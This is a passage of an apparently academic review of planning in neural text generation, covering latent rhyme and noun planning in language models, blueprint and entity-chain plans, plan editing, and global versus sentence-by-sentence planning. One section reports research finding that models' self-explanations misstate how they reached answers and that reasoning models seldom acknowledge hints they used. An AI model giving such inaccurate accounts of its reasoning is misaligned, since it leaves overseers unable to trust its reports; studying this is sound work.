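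In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that claims that a plan shaped the text need evidence from interventions. If a program prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an observer can predict its later output from its current state, but the program isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation that causes the later word and also shapes the words leading up to it.

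One of Hanna and Ameisen's tests uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". A model can't reliably choose between "a" and "an" without some idea of the noun. On examples that needed "an", Qwen3-14B was right more than 80% of the time, while the models with under 2 billion parameters always wrote "a". Switching off the components for the coming noun made the larger models worse at this, and strengthening those components made failing models better. Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in rhyming couplets. The models often settled on a rhyme early, but even the large ones didn't write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

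Maar and colleagues are more confident. They tested 23 open models by adding a vector, at the end of the first line, that pushed the model towards a different rhyme. With the vector, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the models complete the second line again. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words were leading up to it. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models from a billion parameters up.

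In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Anthropic result in four small open models and couldn't. Jacopin replaced everything the model had computed at the line break with the equivalent from a poem with another rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin doesn't regard this as a refutation, since the models were far smaller than Claude.

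Much of the disagreement seems to be about where a model stores the rhyme. Maar and colleagues got consistent effects at the last word of the first line, while Jacopin replaced the vectors at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, and replacing the vector in the best layer redirected 63% of its rhymes.

None of these experiments involved a written plan, and a rhyme is a small thing to plan. In ordinary prose, the classifiers in *Where's the Plan?* predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. It would be a stretch to conclude that a summariser has a complete hidden outline before it writes its blueprint. But the experiments do show that part of a model's output can be fixed in advance without being written down, so a written plan may record a choice made earlier for reasons the plan doesn't contain.

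Asking a model how it produced its output isn't a reliable way to find out. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit in parallel, then combining the two. But its explanation of how it got 95 described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Researchers have tested longer written reasoning by adding a hint about the answer to the question. If the hint changes the answer, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models acknowledged their use of such hints less than 20% of the time. Maar and colleagues link this to hidden planning, because a model that writes a justification for a suggested answer must have had the answer in some form before it started writing.

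However, some written reasoning does reflect how a model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. How far the reasoning could be trusted depended on the model, the task and how the reasoning was built up. Reasoning models also did substantially better than ordinary ones in a test with hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

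Unlike this kind of reasoning, a blueprint can't misstate why the model selected certain facts, because it gives no reasons. But a reader may supply reasons and mistake the list of selected facts for an explanation of the selection.

### Checking the plan anyway

A plan can help a reader check a text even if it doesn't fully explain how the text came about. For example, a reader can catch the false Booker Prize by comparing just one short question and answer with the sources.

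Software can do some of this work. Narayan and colleagues removed the plan items that couldn't be answered from the input and had the models write from the rest. The share of supported sentences rose modestly for all three blueprint models on all three datasets, for example from 60.6% to 64.4% for the end-to-end model on WikiCatSum. This was also an intervention on encoder-decoders, since the plan changed while the input stayed the same. Some of the improvement may come from the models having less to write about and so fewer chances to make errors.

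The check covers only what is in the plan, so it would miss the teachers from Kerala. On television recaps, the person checking would spend effort on items that never appear in the text. The check also depends heavily on the quality of the plan. Grenander and colleagues found that their small model's summaries often followed its plans well, but the plans contained unsupported claims about as often as the summaries did. Someone still has to read the text after checking the plan.

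To find out why an item is in the plan, a researcher has to experiment on the input. For example, they could delete the web page that mentions a prize, run the model again and see whether the Booker pair disappears. If it does, the page contributed to the mistake. If it doesn't, the prize may have come from the model's training. A readable plan makes such experiments easier because two short lists of questions and answers are easier to compare than two differently worded articles.

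## Can people steer content and order by editing the plan?

When someone edits a plan, the new text should contain the requested content in the requested order, keep everything else unchanged and stay true to the source. Deletions and mild reorderings come fairly close to this. Additions and unusual orders are riskier, and even a deletion can introduce new content.

### Forcing a plan on the decoder

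The usual technique is decoder prompting, which works because a decoder simply continues from whatever tokens are already in its output. It has four steps:

1. The encoder reads the document *d*, and the decoder writes a plan *c* and a summary as usual.
2. A person or a program changes the plan to *c′*.
3. The software puts *c′* at the start of the decoder's output, followed by the marker that opens the summary, as if the decoder had written both.
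4. The decoder continues from there and writes a new summary *s′* with probability p(s′|c′, d).

Editing the plan doesn't require retraining the model. However, the formula then no longer includes p(c′|d), the probability that the model would have written the edited plan c′ itself. That factor normally keeps most implausible plans from reaching the writing stage, and forcing a plan removes this safeguard.

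Narayan and colleagues edited FROST's entity chain for a news article in which Lord Browne, the former chief executive of BP, talks about costs in the oil industry.

| Edit | Chain forced on the decoder | Resulting summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | Browne, BP | "Lord Browne, the former boss of BP" warns that rising costs could put some oil companies out of business |
| Reordering | BP, Browne | The same warning, from "the former boss of BP, Lord Browne" |
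| Addition | BBC, BP, Browne | Browne tells the BBC that the industry is in danger of "going to the wall" |
| Replacement | Brent Crude | "The former boss of the world's biggest oil company" expects no recovery in the oil price until next year |
| Replacement | Brent Crude, Unions | "The former chief executive of the Unions" thinks oil companies must cut costs dramatically to survive |

The reordering worked as intended, although it was a very small change. Adding the BBC also changed the wording of the warning, which nobody had asked for. The Brent Crude edit removed the names Browne and BP, but the summary still referred to Browne with a description that wrongly implied BP is the world's biggest oil company. Deleting a name from an entity chain therefore doesn't reliably remove the person from the summary. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that the model isn't strictly constrained to follow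 the chain, and suggest adding such a constraint in later work.

### Editing questions and answers

With a blueprint, a user can change a claim as well as a name. In one example from Narayan and colleagues, the query is about the difference between an Old English Bulldog and an English Bulldog. The end-to-end model's plan described the Old English Bulldog as a breed that is "no longer extinct", and the generated text contained the garbled phrase "is no extinct". A user changed "no longer extinct" to "now extinct" in the plan's question. The user also replaced a question-answer pair about other extinct breeds with one stating that the dog was bred for fighting in public arenas.

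The new text reflects both edits. It states that the breed is now extinct and adds, "It was bred for fighting in public arenas." But the user had supplied that answer, so the model only had to phrase it. The text still doesn't answer the query, because neither pair mentions the English Bulldog.

A user can shorten the text by deleting pairs from the plan. For a query about where in the world Hinduism is usually found, the model wrote a plan of nine pairs and a text of four sentences. After a user removed most of the pairs, the model wrote only the first sentence, which describes Hinduism as a religion and way of life "widely practiced in the Indian subcontinent". That phrase answers the query, but none of the nine pairs mentions where people practise Hinduism, so the user kept the answer by luck and would have had no pair to edit if it had been wrong.

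### Removing what the source doesn't support

Software can make some edits automatically, so researchers can test them on thousands of examples. In the FROST experiments, Narayan and colleagues deleted every entity, or part of an entity, that didn't appear in the article, and then made the decoder use the shortened chain. They did this for XSum with two versions of the model, one trained on all the data and the other only on examples whose summaries contain no entities from outside the article.

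They also split the test set by whether the article contains every entity in the human-written reference summary. It does in 3,500 examples and doesn't in the other 7,800. Three raters scored faithfulness from 1 to 5 on summaries of 50 articles per set. Each cell shows the score before and after the edit.

| Training data | Entities in the reference | Entity precision | Human faithfulness | ROUGE-1 |
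|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All in the article | 0.751 → 0.943 | 4.13 → 4.09 | 45.1 → 45.0 |
| All | Some not in the article | 0.357 → 0.746 | 3.31 → 3.53 | 49.0 → 44.9 |
| Filtered | All in the article | 0.806 → 0.943 | 4.19 → 4.41 | 44.9 → 44.6 |
| Filtered | Some not in the article | 0.491 → 0.826 | 3.55 → 3.85 | 44.3 → 42.9 |

Entity precision rose sharply in every row, as expected, because the edit removes exactly the entities that the score penalises. More surprisingly, the score didn't reach 1. In the second row, the edited chains contained only entities from the article, but about a quarter of the entities in the summaries were still not in the article. Some of these may be matching errors, but the decoder probably added most of them.

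The human ratings changed much less. The paper says human-rated faithfulness improved in every case, but the rating in the first row fell slightly, and none of the four before-and-after differences is statistically significant. The clearest result comes from combining the two methods. On the harder test set, the model with both filtered training and the edit scored 3.85, significantly better than the 3.31 of the model with neither.

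The large drop in ROUGE in the second row may not reflect a loss of quality, because the references there contain names and numbers that the article lacks, and leaving them out lowers a model's score. Raters scored the edited summaries slightly higher for overall quality (3.13, up from 2.81), though this difference isn't significant either.

Entity precision can overstate the benefit, as one example shows. In the reference summary, the football club Walsall signed Luke Leahy from Falkirk on a two-year contract. FROST's plan contained "Liam Leahy" and the number two, and the software deleted "Liam" and "two" because neither was in the article. The model then wrote that Walsall had signed Leahy "on a free transfer".

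Deleting "Liam" from the plan removed a mistake, but deleting "two" replaced a detail supported by the reference with a claim that the transfer was free. The reference doesn't mention a fee, and output from the versions with filtered training described the fee as "undisclosed", which contradicts the claim of a free transfer. Entity precision can't detect this unsupported claim because "free transfer" is not a name, date or number.

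### The same edit on blueprints

Removing blueprint items that the input couldn't answer made the texts modestly more faithful, but it could also make them less informative. Narayan and colleagues compared it with a simpler edit on the iterative model, which plans and writes one sentence at a time. Here the software allowed only one question-answer pair per sentence, without checking whether the input supported it. These are the iterative model's results:

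| Dataset | Plan | Supported sentences | RougeLSum | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuaMuSe | Unedited | 84.8 | 56.5 | 36.0 |
| | Unsupported pairs removed | 85.5 | 56.3 | 36.0 |
| | One pair per sentence | 85.7 | 55.6 | 35.0 |
| WikiCatSum | Unedited | 64.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 |
| | Unsupported pairs removed | 66.6 | 38.8 | 18.1 |
| | One pair per sentence | 65.4 | 38.8 | 18.9 |
| SummScreen | Unedited | 20.8 | 29.9 | 7.6 |
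| | Unsupported pairs removed | 24.1 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| | One pair per sentence | 24.8 | 27.9 | 6.6 |

On AQuaMuSe, where the answers are mostly copied from the source, neither edit made much difference. On the television recaps, removing unsupported pairs raised faithfulness by 3.3 points but lowered the informativeness score, which was already very low, by about 15%. The other two blueprint models show a similar trade-off on WikiCatSum and SummScreen.

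Limiting each sentence to one pair made the text about as faithful as checking the pairs against the source did, with no significant difference on any dataset. Narayan and colleagues suggest that simplicity alone may reduce hallucination. Some of the gain could also come from the scoring. A sentence with one true claim and one false claim counts as unsupported and scores 0. If the model splits it into two sentences, they average 0.5, although the text is no more accurate.

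A single pair also doesn't stop the model from adding details. In the article on Abraham Verghese, the model mentioned the teachers from Kerala again, although the plan for that sentence gave only India.

Deleting pairs can even lead the model to add more information from outside the plan. On the television recaps, the raters' score for such information rose from 1.53 to 1.89 out of 3 after the unsupported pairs were deleted. As with the free transfer, the model seems to have replaced some of the missing content with material that nobody could have checked in the plan.

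### Changing the order

Data-to-text systems offer better evidence on order, since the facts stay the same and only their arrangement changes. PlanGen, the model in *Plan-then-Generate*, uses a plan that lists the labels of the facts, such as date, opponent and result. One network predicts the list, and a BART model turns the data and the list into text. During part of its training, BART receives a reward for each text it writes:

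reward = BLEU(human text, generated text) + BLEU(requested plan, plan recovered from the generated text)

The second term is high when the facts appear in the requested order. When the reward was added, the match with plans taken from human texts rose from 75.6 to 80.3.

PlanGen can reorder facts within a sentence and across sentences. Given five WebNLG facts about the astronaut Alan Bean, it started with his nationality and birthplace under one plan and with his selection by NASA under another. The second version begins, "Alan Bean was selected by NASA in 1963 as a test pilot." The data list 1963 as the year of his selection and test pilot as his occupation, but do not include NASA selecting him as a test pilot. The model merged the two facts because the new order put them next to each other.

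Such shifts in meaning may be uncommon. Raters scored PlanGen's texts from its own plans and from randomly shuffled plans on a scale from 0 to 2, using 200 inputs from ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia table cells with one-sentence descriptions. Shuffling barely changed faithfulness (1.79 to 1.78) or fluency, but the score for following the plan fell from 1.74 to 1.55. Human-written sentences scored only 1.75 for following the plan, partly because the software that recovers plans from texts makes mistakes, so PlanGen's 1.74 with its own plans was about as high as could be expected.

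To learn to follow a planned order, a model must be trained on plans that match their texts. Leng, Portet and colleagues tested this on WebNLG in *Controllable Neural Natural Language Generation* (2020). They trained one small Transformer on facts ordered and grouped into sentences as in the human texts, and another on facts without this matching. The table gives the share of texts with the planned number of sentences and the similarity between the planned and actual order of entities.

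| Training plans | Test plans | Correct number of sentences | Entity order | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the texts | Standard | 99.4% | 90.6% | 51.2 |
| Matched to the texts | Random | 82.3% | 81.2% | 50.2 |
| Not matched | Standard | 68.9% | 45.6% | 57.0 |

With the same test plans, matched training doubled the similarity in entity order. It also lowered BLEU by almost six points, probably because the unmatched model could use whatever order was most common in the human texts. The 99.4% figure is less impressive than it looks, since Leng and colleagues link it to plans that call for a single sentence. Random plans, which split the facts into several groups, are a better test of how the model handles unusual requests, and it still followed them fairly well.

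Leng and colleagues also compared two ways of controlling length. Giving the model a word count along with the facts reduced the mean squared error in length from 25.9 to 8.1, or from a typical error of about five words to about three. Forcing the decoder to stop near the limit barely reduced the error, to 25.1, and in one case cut a sentence off before it named the city that the subject led. The word count in the input works better because the model can use it from the first word, as it can with a shortened plan.

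### Why unfamiliar plans are risky

The decoder is trained on plans that come from finished texts, so every training plan has at least one good text that fits it, and nearly every plan suits its document. An edited plan may not suit its document, and there may be no good text that fits it.

The "Unions" edit is the clearest failure. According to the reference summary, Browne used to run BP, so "the former chief executive of the Unions" is false. An entity chain can't specify what the unions did, so the model had to fill in their role. It apparently kept "former chief executive of" from the story about Browne and put the new name where BP belonged. A question such as "What did the unions say about job losses?" would have made the request clear, but the model might still have invented an answer if the article had none.

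PlanGen failed in a similar way on a table about the 1956 Sun Bowl, in which the George Washington Colonials beat Texas Western 13–0. The plan put the opponent first and the winning team last. The model began with the Colonials anyway, then added "by George Washington Colonials" to match the end of the plan. It could have followed the requested order with a sentence such as "Texas Western lost the 1956 Sun Bowl 13–0 to the George Washington Colonials." *Plan-then-Generate* says the failure comes from plan patterns that are rare in training and suggests filtering them out by counting which labels usually follow each other. Filtering would help a program that generates varied texts automatically, but it would reject the plan of a user who wants the unusual order.

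A similar problem occurs with plans that people can't read. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) studied models that write restaurant reviews from a hidden code for four attributes, including sentiment and cuisine. One method adjusts the code until the model's own classifiers detect the requested attributes, but the resulting reviews had the right attributes only 41% to 47% of the time, close to the 42.5% expected by chance. These codes were three to seven times farther from the training codes than codes that worked. Moving them closer to the training codes raised accuracy to 57% on one model and 53% on another.

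This is only an analogy for text plans, since the bad codes often led to repetitive or off-topic text that a reader would notice at once, whereas the sentence about the unions is fluent. But in both cases, a control signal can look right and still be unlike anything the generator has learned to use.

### When users write the plan

The software edits above are deletions, the easiest kind of edit to automate. Text-Blueprint, a web application from Huot and colleagues, lets people remove question-answer pairs themselves, for example to drop orange sunsets from an explanation of the blue sky. They can also switch to the version without answers and type in their own questions.

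Huot and colleagues show six examples of edited question plans. In one, the user replaced a question about Gustave Eiffel's part in building the Statue of Liberty with one about how the statue got to New York. The new text drops Eiffel and describes the statue as "later transported to New York City where it was reconstructed". This covers the new topic but doesn't explain how the statue got there.

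The edit also changed something the user hadn't touched. In the original text, Marshal Nicolas Luckner, who died in 1794, presented the statue to the American ambassador in the 1880s. The new text omits Luckner, even though the questions about the presentation stayed the same. The change was an improvement, but the user could not have planned or predicted it from the list of questions. Both plans also include a question about the year the statue was designed, but neither text gives a year for the design.

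A question the sources may not answer is even riskier. For a text about the *Game of Thrones* character Cersei Lannister, a user asked whether the actress had received any awards and whether she was famous. The model didn't name an award, but it wrote about "widespread critical acclaim" and called her "one of the most popular and longest-running actors on television", which is at best a big exaggeration.

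A few chosen examples can't show how often such edits succeed. Huot and colleagues expected manual editing to have more potential than automatic filtering, since people can also spot wrong answers and irrelevant questions, but they left measuring human edits to future work. They cite two studies from 2022 in which people preferred summarisation systems they could control, and trusted them more on unfamiliar topics. These findings are a good reason to offer the controls, but they don't show that the edited texts are more accurate. Extra trust could do harm on an unfamiliar topic, where users are least able to notice mistakes.

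### How to score an edit

Measuring human edits properly would be harder than it sounds. Lorandi and Belz's *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* used the same datasets and automatic measures to test 12 systems that control sentiment, topic or keywords. None of the systems writes a plan, but a list of required keywords is much like an entity chain.

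The results depended heavily on what counted as success. Each request had four keywords. BOLT included at least one of them in 99% of its texts but all four in only 27%. For Llama 2, prompted without examples, the figures were 90% and 28%. C BART, which builds its text around the keywords, included all four every time. A study of plan editing could therefore make a weak system look excellent if it gave credit for following only some of a user's changes.

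An average score across two controls can overstate how often both work in the same text. When Lorandi and Belz asked for a sentiment and a topic together, one system scored 75% on average across the two but got both right in only 54% of its texts. A person who edits both the content and the order of a plan needs both changes to work at once.

Published scores can also depend on who measures them. Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their results with the original papers, and found five lower and three higher. The largest drop was for DExperts, whose score for producing the requested sentiment fell from 95.4% to 50.5%, about what guessing would achieve.

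PlanGen's automatic score for following its plan deserves similar caution. The program that recovers a plan from each text for scoring also supplied the training plans and the reward, so the model may have learned some of the program's quirks along with the requested order. The human ratings on shuffled plans don't have this weakness, so they are better evidence that people can control order.

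## Is it better to plan a whole summary first or one sentence at a time?

FROST and the end-to-end blueprint model use global planning, which means they plan the whole text before writing it. A person needs this complete plan to move its last item to the front before the model starts writing. The iterative blueprint model uses incremental planning, so it plans and writes each sentence before planning the next. In the web application from Huot and colleagues, people can select or deselect items in a global plan, but not in the iterative mode. Changing an item there would change its sentence, and the model would then have to redo every plan that follows.

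Global planning is more convenient for editing, but two studies that compared the approaches seem to conflict on which produces better text. In the FROST experiments, global planning gave better summaries of news articles, while in the blueprint experiments, incremental planning gave more faithful texts. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured and what information their incremental models had.

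### The same summary in both orders

The FROST study by Narayan and colleagues sets out the two-sentence summary of *Frozen* in both formats.

| Step | Global planning | Incremental planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan: Frozen, Disney / Princess Anna, Kristoff, Snow Queen Elsa | Plan: Frozen, Disney |
| 2 | Sentence about the film's message | Sentence about the film's message |
| 3 | Sentence about the search for Elsa | Plan: Princess Anna, Kristoff, Snow Queen Elsa |
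| 4 | – | Sentence about the search for Elsa |

Apart from a few markers, the decoder writes the same names and words in both cases. With a global plan, it has already listed the three characters for the second sentence when it writes the first, so it can leave the plot for later. With incremental planning, it writes the first sentence without a plan for the second, but it can then adapt the second plan to what the first sentence contains.

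If the generator wrote "Frozen is Disney's story of two sisters, Anna and Elsa" as its first sentence, a global plan would still require the second sentence to mention both sisters, even though the reader has just met them. An incremental planner could move on to the film's message instead.

Writing *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the entity chains of the two sentences and *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the sentences themselves, the probability of the whole output under global planning is

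p(c₁|d) · p(c₂|c₁, d) · p(s₁|c₁, c₂, d) · p(s₂|c₁, c₂, s₁, d)

and under FROST's incremental version it is

p(c₁|d) · p(s₁|c₁, d) · p(c₂|c₁, s₁, d) · p(s₂|c₁, s₁, c₂, d)

The outer factors are identical, so for a two-sentence summary the two methods differ only in whether the second chain comes before or after the first sentence. Both lines follow exactly from the chain rule of probability, so a model that had learned every probability perfectly would produce the same mix of summaries either way. Any difference in practice comes from how well a real network learns the middle factors and how well the software searches for a good output.

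### How the iterative blueprint model works

The iterative model needs training examples that stop partway through a text. The researchers attach each question-answer pair to a sentence, so that the blueprint *b* becomes a series of small plans *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on. A text with two sentences then yields three training examples:

| Encoder reads | Decoder starts from | Model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
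| d | Nothing (an empty placeholder) | b₁, then s₁ |
| d | s₁ | b₂, then s₂ |
| d | s₁, s₂ | The end marker |

In general, a text of *n* sentences gives *n* + 1 examples. The last one teaches the model to stop by producing the end marker instead of another plan when the text is complete.

The software excludes the sentences in the middle column from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For the two-sentence text, this leaves

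−log p(b₁, s₁|d) − log p(b₂, s₂|s₁, d) − log p(end|s₁, s₂, d)

Without this mask, the model would train on the first sentence three times, twice with no plan before it, so it would learn to skip planning.

To generate a text, the software runs the same procedure with the model's own sentences. The model writes a plan and a sentence, the software keeps the sentence and drops the plan, and the decoder starts again from all the sentences so far. This repeats until the end marker appears. The software never revises earlier sentences, so a false statement in the first sentence becomes part of the context for everything after it.

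The second term of the loss contains *s*₁ but not *b*₁. When the iterative model plans a sentence, it has the earlier sentences in front of it but none of the earlier plans. FROST's sentence-level variant has both. The difference is easy to overlook because both models alternate between planning and writing:

| Model | Available when planning sentence 2 | Available when writing sentence 1 |
|---|---|---|
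| Global planning | Input, plan 1 | Input, plans 1 and 2 |
| FROST, one sentence at a time | Input, plan 1, sentence 1 | Input, plan 1 |
| Iterative blueprint | Input, sentence 1 | Input, plan 1 |

Dropping the old plans usually loses little, because a sentence that follows its plan contains the same facts. It matters when a sentence leaves out something that was planned. If the first plan includes Verghese's work as a doctor but the first sentence doesn't mention it, the next step's context has no record that it was planned. The model may plan it again, or the summary may never mention it.

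Planning one sentence at a time reduces the amount of text the decoder has to handle. A SummScreen recap with its blueprint averages 598 words, about 470 of them in the blueprint. If the recap has seven sentences and the blueprint's question-answer pairs are spread evenly among them, each sentence's plan takes about 67 words. Even at the last sentence, the decoder then handles only the recap's 127 words and one 67-word plan, fewer than 200 words in all. If it kept every earlier plan, as FROST's variant does, it would handle all 598 words by the end.

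### The test on news highlights

Narayan and colleagues compared planning the whole summary first with planning one sentence at a time on CNN/DailyMail. They couldn't use XSum because its summaries are one sentence long, which makes the two formats identical. They fine-tuned the large PEGASUS model once for each format, without pretraining on entity chains, so that such pretraining wouldn't favor either format. The results below are for the validation set, where the reference summaries contain 92,225 entities. ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs.

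| Planning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Entity F1 | Entities written | Of these, in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.01 | 22.57 | 41.99 | 50.66 | 100,083 | 49,959 |
| One sentence at a time | 44.71 | 22.51 | 41.83 | 52.06 | 90,416 | 48,762 |
| Whole summary first | 45.70 | 22.61 | 42.69 | 53.82 | 95,740 | 51,716 |

Global planning scored highest on every metric. Incremental planning improved entity selection compared with using no plan, but its ROUGE scores were slightly lower than the unplanned model's. The gaps were small, though. Global planning beat incremental planning by about one point on ROUGE-1 and a tenth of a point on ROUGE-2.

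The global planner covered more of the reference's entities than the incremental planner because it wrote more entities with about the same accuracy. Of the entities it wrote, 54.0% were in the reference, compared with 53.9% for the incremental planner. It wrote 5,324 more entities in total and 2,954 more that matched the reference. The unplanned model wrote the most entities, but only half of them matched.

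One of the study's two reasons for expecting global planning to do better is that it should suffer less from "local correlations", the tendency to pick the next item because it often follows the last few words. A sentence-by-sentence planner that has just written about Disney might pick another name that usually appears near Disney, whether or not that name is important in the article. A global planner chooses names based only on the article and the other names in the plan. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

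The other reason is that a global planner should be better at deciding where sentences end and at avoiding wordy summaries, since it settles the number of sentences before writing any. The entity counts don't support this very well. If incremental planning led to rambling, it would probably produce too many entities, but it produced fewer than the human writers did. It may have stopped too early, since it has to choose after each sentence whether to continue. Summary lengths for the incremental version would help settle this, but the published comparison contains only the scores and counts above.

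After this test, the researchers used global plans for the rest of their work on FROST, including the long pretraining. They therefore tested incremental entity planning only once, on one dataset, and never tuned it further.

### The test on blueprints

The blueprint study by Narayan and colleagues used longer texts and much more detailed plans. The table shows RougeLSum and the percentage of supported sentences. The multitask model counts as a global planner here because it generates all the answers in its blueprint before the text.

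| Dataset | RougeLSum, no plan (LongT5) | RougeLSum, end-to-end | RougeLSum, multitask | RougeLSum, iterative | Supported, end-to-end | Supported, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuaMuSe | 61.4 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 56.5 | 83.64 | 84.77 |
| WikiCatSum | 41.0 | 39.8 | 42.3 | 39.5 | 60.56 | 64.37 |
| SummScreen | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.9 | 29.9 | 8.53 | 20.84 |

The iterative model was the most faithful of the blueprint models on all three datasets. It led the end-to-end model by about one point on AQuaMuSe (not a statistically significant difference), nearly four points on WikiCatSum and more than twelve on SummScreen. Both models still scored low on SummScreen, where about four in five of the iterative model's sentences about television episodes lacked support by this measure.

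The ROUGE results are quite different. LongT5 without a plan beat the iterative model on every dataset, by almost five points on AQuaMuSe. The end-to-end model also beat the iterative model on AQuaMuSe and slightly on WikiCatSum, but fell behind it on SummScreen. The multitask model beat the iterative model on every dataset, by two to three points.

ROUGE is the only kind of score that both studies report for both kinds of planning, and their ROUGE results mostly agree. Global planning brought the text closer to the human reference in the FROST test and in five of the six comparisons between the iterative model and a global blueprint model. The published comparison of FROST's two formats has no faithfulness score, so it can't contradict the blueprint study's main finding. The apparent conflict comes largely from comparing two different measures, how much of the expected content a summary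 contains and how much of its content is true to the source.

The iterative model's higher faithfulness on SummScreen doesn't seem to come from including less information. 20.8% of its sentences were supported, compared with 8.4% for LongT5, and both models scored 7.6 for informativeness. On AQuaMuSe, LongT5 was only slightly less faithful (82.5%) and had a much better ROUGE score, so planning each sentence has no clear benefit for users there, apart from the plan itself.

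The entailment score also doesn't measure most of what a global plan is supposed to provide, because it averages judgements of separate sentences. A summary that made the same supported claim three times in different words would score 100, and so would one that presented supported claims in a confusing order. The score therefore can't show whether incremental planning makes a text repetitive or badly organised.

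### What did readers think?

Human raters can notice such problems. They ranked the iterative model's text as the most fluent less often than text from LongT5, which doesn't plan, on both AQuaMuSe (30% vs. 49% of cases) and WikiCatSum (28% vs. 35%). The two models were about level on the television recaps in SummScreen (44% vs. 42%).

Planning itself is more likely to hurt the iterative model's fluency than the lack of a global plan, since LongT5 has no global plan either. The iterative model has to fit particular question-answer pairs into each sentence, which can make the prose stiff. Copying may matter too. On AQuaMuSe, a model can do well by copying several fluent sentences in a row, and stopping to plan after every sentence probably interrupts this. That would help explain why the iterative model's ROUGE deficit was largest on that dataset.

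The iterative model might also generate the same question twice, because it has no access to its earlier plans. Its access to the sentences already written should prevent some of this repetition, since the next plan is unlikely to include a fact that is already in the text.

On SummScreen, however, even the blueprints extracted from the human recaps had a redundancy rating of 96% and poor coherence. A model trained on repetitive plans will learn to write them, whether it plans the whole summary first or one sentence at a time. Many of the repeats are probably two wordings of one question about the same sentence. The iterative model writes both wordings in a single step, so showing it the earlier plans wouldn't remove these repeats.

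A highly redundant SummScreen plan is therefore poor evidence against either approach. Changing the plan's content may help more than switching approaches. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* argues that questions about whole discourse units, which are roughly clauses, give a more cohesive and less redundant plan than questions whose answers are mostly names. Its joint model puts all of these questions before the summary, so it also plans the whole summary first.

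### How much does the output limit explain?

The 512-token output limit that cut off many of the end-to-end model's television recaps also applied to its training examples. Many of those examples presumably contained a long list of questions followed by only part of a recap, or none of it, so the model had far fewer complete recaps to learn from than the iterative model did.

On SummScreen's television recaps, the end-to-end model had the lowest ROUGE score of the four, probably mainly because its full blueprint didn't fit. The multitask model, which had a shorter global plan, scored highest.

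The limit is a less convincing explanation for the difference in faithfulness. Cutting a recap short removes sentences from the end but doesn't make the remaining ones false. It could still lower the score indirectly, through the damaged training examples or a last sentence that breaks off halfway. This may account for some of the 12-point gap between the end-to-end and iterative models, but measuring how much would require a run at a higher limit.

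Several of the other comparisons have nothing to do with the limit:

- LongT5 had to write only the recap on SummScreen, and it was still far less faithful than the iterative model.
- On WikiCatSum, a typical blueprint and text fit within the limit, and the iterative model was still almost four points more faithful than the end-to-end model.
- On AQuaMuSe, the end-to-end model had the better ROUGE score in spite of its longer output.
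- In the FROST test, the decoder could write 256 tokens, plenty for a short summary and a list of names. Both formats also contain the same material, so length can't account for the difference between them.

Huot and colleagues say one reason to plan incrementally is that long sequences are generally hard to write. This could explain part of the WikiCatSum result, since the end-to-end model has to write a single sequence of nearly 300 words, while the iterative model writes only a short plan and one sentence at a time.

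### Names are easier to plan ahead than claims

The kind of plan probably matters as well. A CNN/DailyMail chain contains seven or eight names, dates and numbers, so choosing them in advance is fairly easy and commits the model to very little. Many different second sentences could include "Princess Anna, Kristoff, Snow Queen Elsa", so the plan will rarely clash with whatever first sentence the model writes.

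A blueprint commits the model to particular claims. For a SummScreen recap, an end-to-end model has to plan about 28 questions and answers before it writes any of the text. If the fifth answer is wrong, later questions may build on it, and the recap may repeat all the resulting mistakes. The iterative model plans a few claims at a time and can base the next ones on the complete sentences it has already written, which state how the people and events are connected. This may be why its plans were better, although a wrong sentence can also lead to further errors.

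On WikiCatSum, the iterative model was more faithful to the sources than the end-to-end model, but judging by the grounding scores, it didn't follow its plans any more closely. The improvement presumably came from better plans, or from the details that the model added to them.

For stories, by contrast, Grenander and colleagues argue that a plan should come from the whole document rather than one sentence, because narrative structure runs across sentence boundaries. In the *CSI* episode, for instance, the suspicion that falls on the dog makes sense only in light of the couple's deaths, and a planner that handles one sentence at a time can't record that connection. The iterative model's good SummScreen scores don't refute this, because checking whether each sentence is supported doesn't measure whether the plot is coherent.

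The existing results can't separate these explanations, since the two studies differ in their plans, datasets, models and measures. A cleaner experiment would train one model on the same blueprints in three formats: the whole plan first, one sentence at a time with the earlier plans kept, and one sentence at a time with the earlier plans dropped. The output limit would have to be high enough for a complete SummScreen target, and raters would have to judge the organisation of the whole text as well as its individual sentences. If the global version then matched the iterative one on faithfulness, that would mean the iterative model's advantage on television recaps came mostly from the output limit.

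## Does the answer change for game reports, stories and other long texts?

A global plan commits the model for much longer in a 15-paragraph baseball report or a story of several thousand words than in a three-sentence news summary, but an incremental planner has more chances to repeat itself or drift off topic. Results on longer texts are mixed. Incremental planning did slightly better on baseball reports, while readers clearly preferred global planning for very short stories. Large language models seem to benefit from revising their outlines, but the experiments that found this also changed other things.

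### Two planners for the same games

Puduppully and Lapata's macro planner chooses the content of every paragraph of a game report before writing starts. *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (Puduppully, Fu and Lapata, 2022) introduced a model that chooses the content of each paragraph only after writing the previous one. Both papers use RotoWire and MLB, a collection of about 26,000 baseball games whose reports average 542 tokens.

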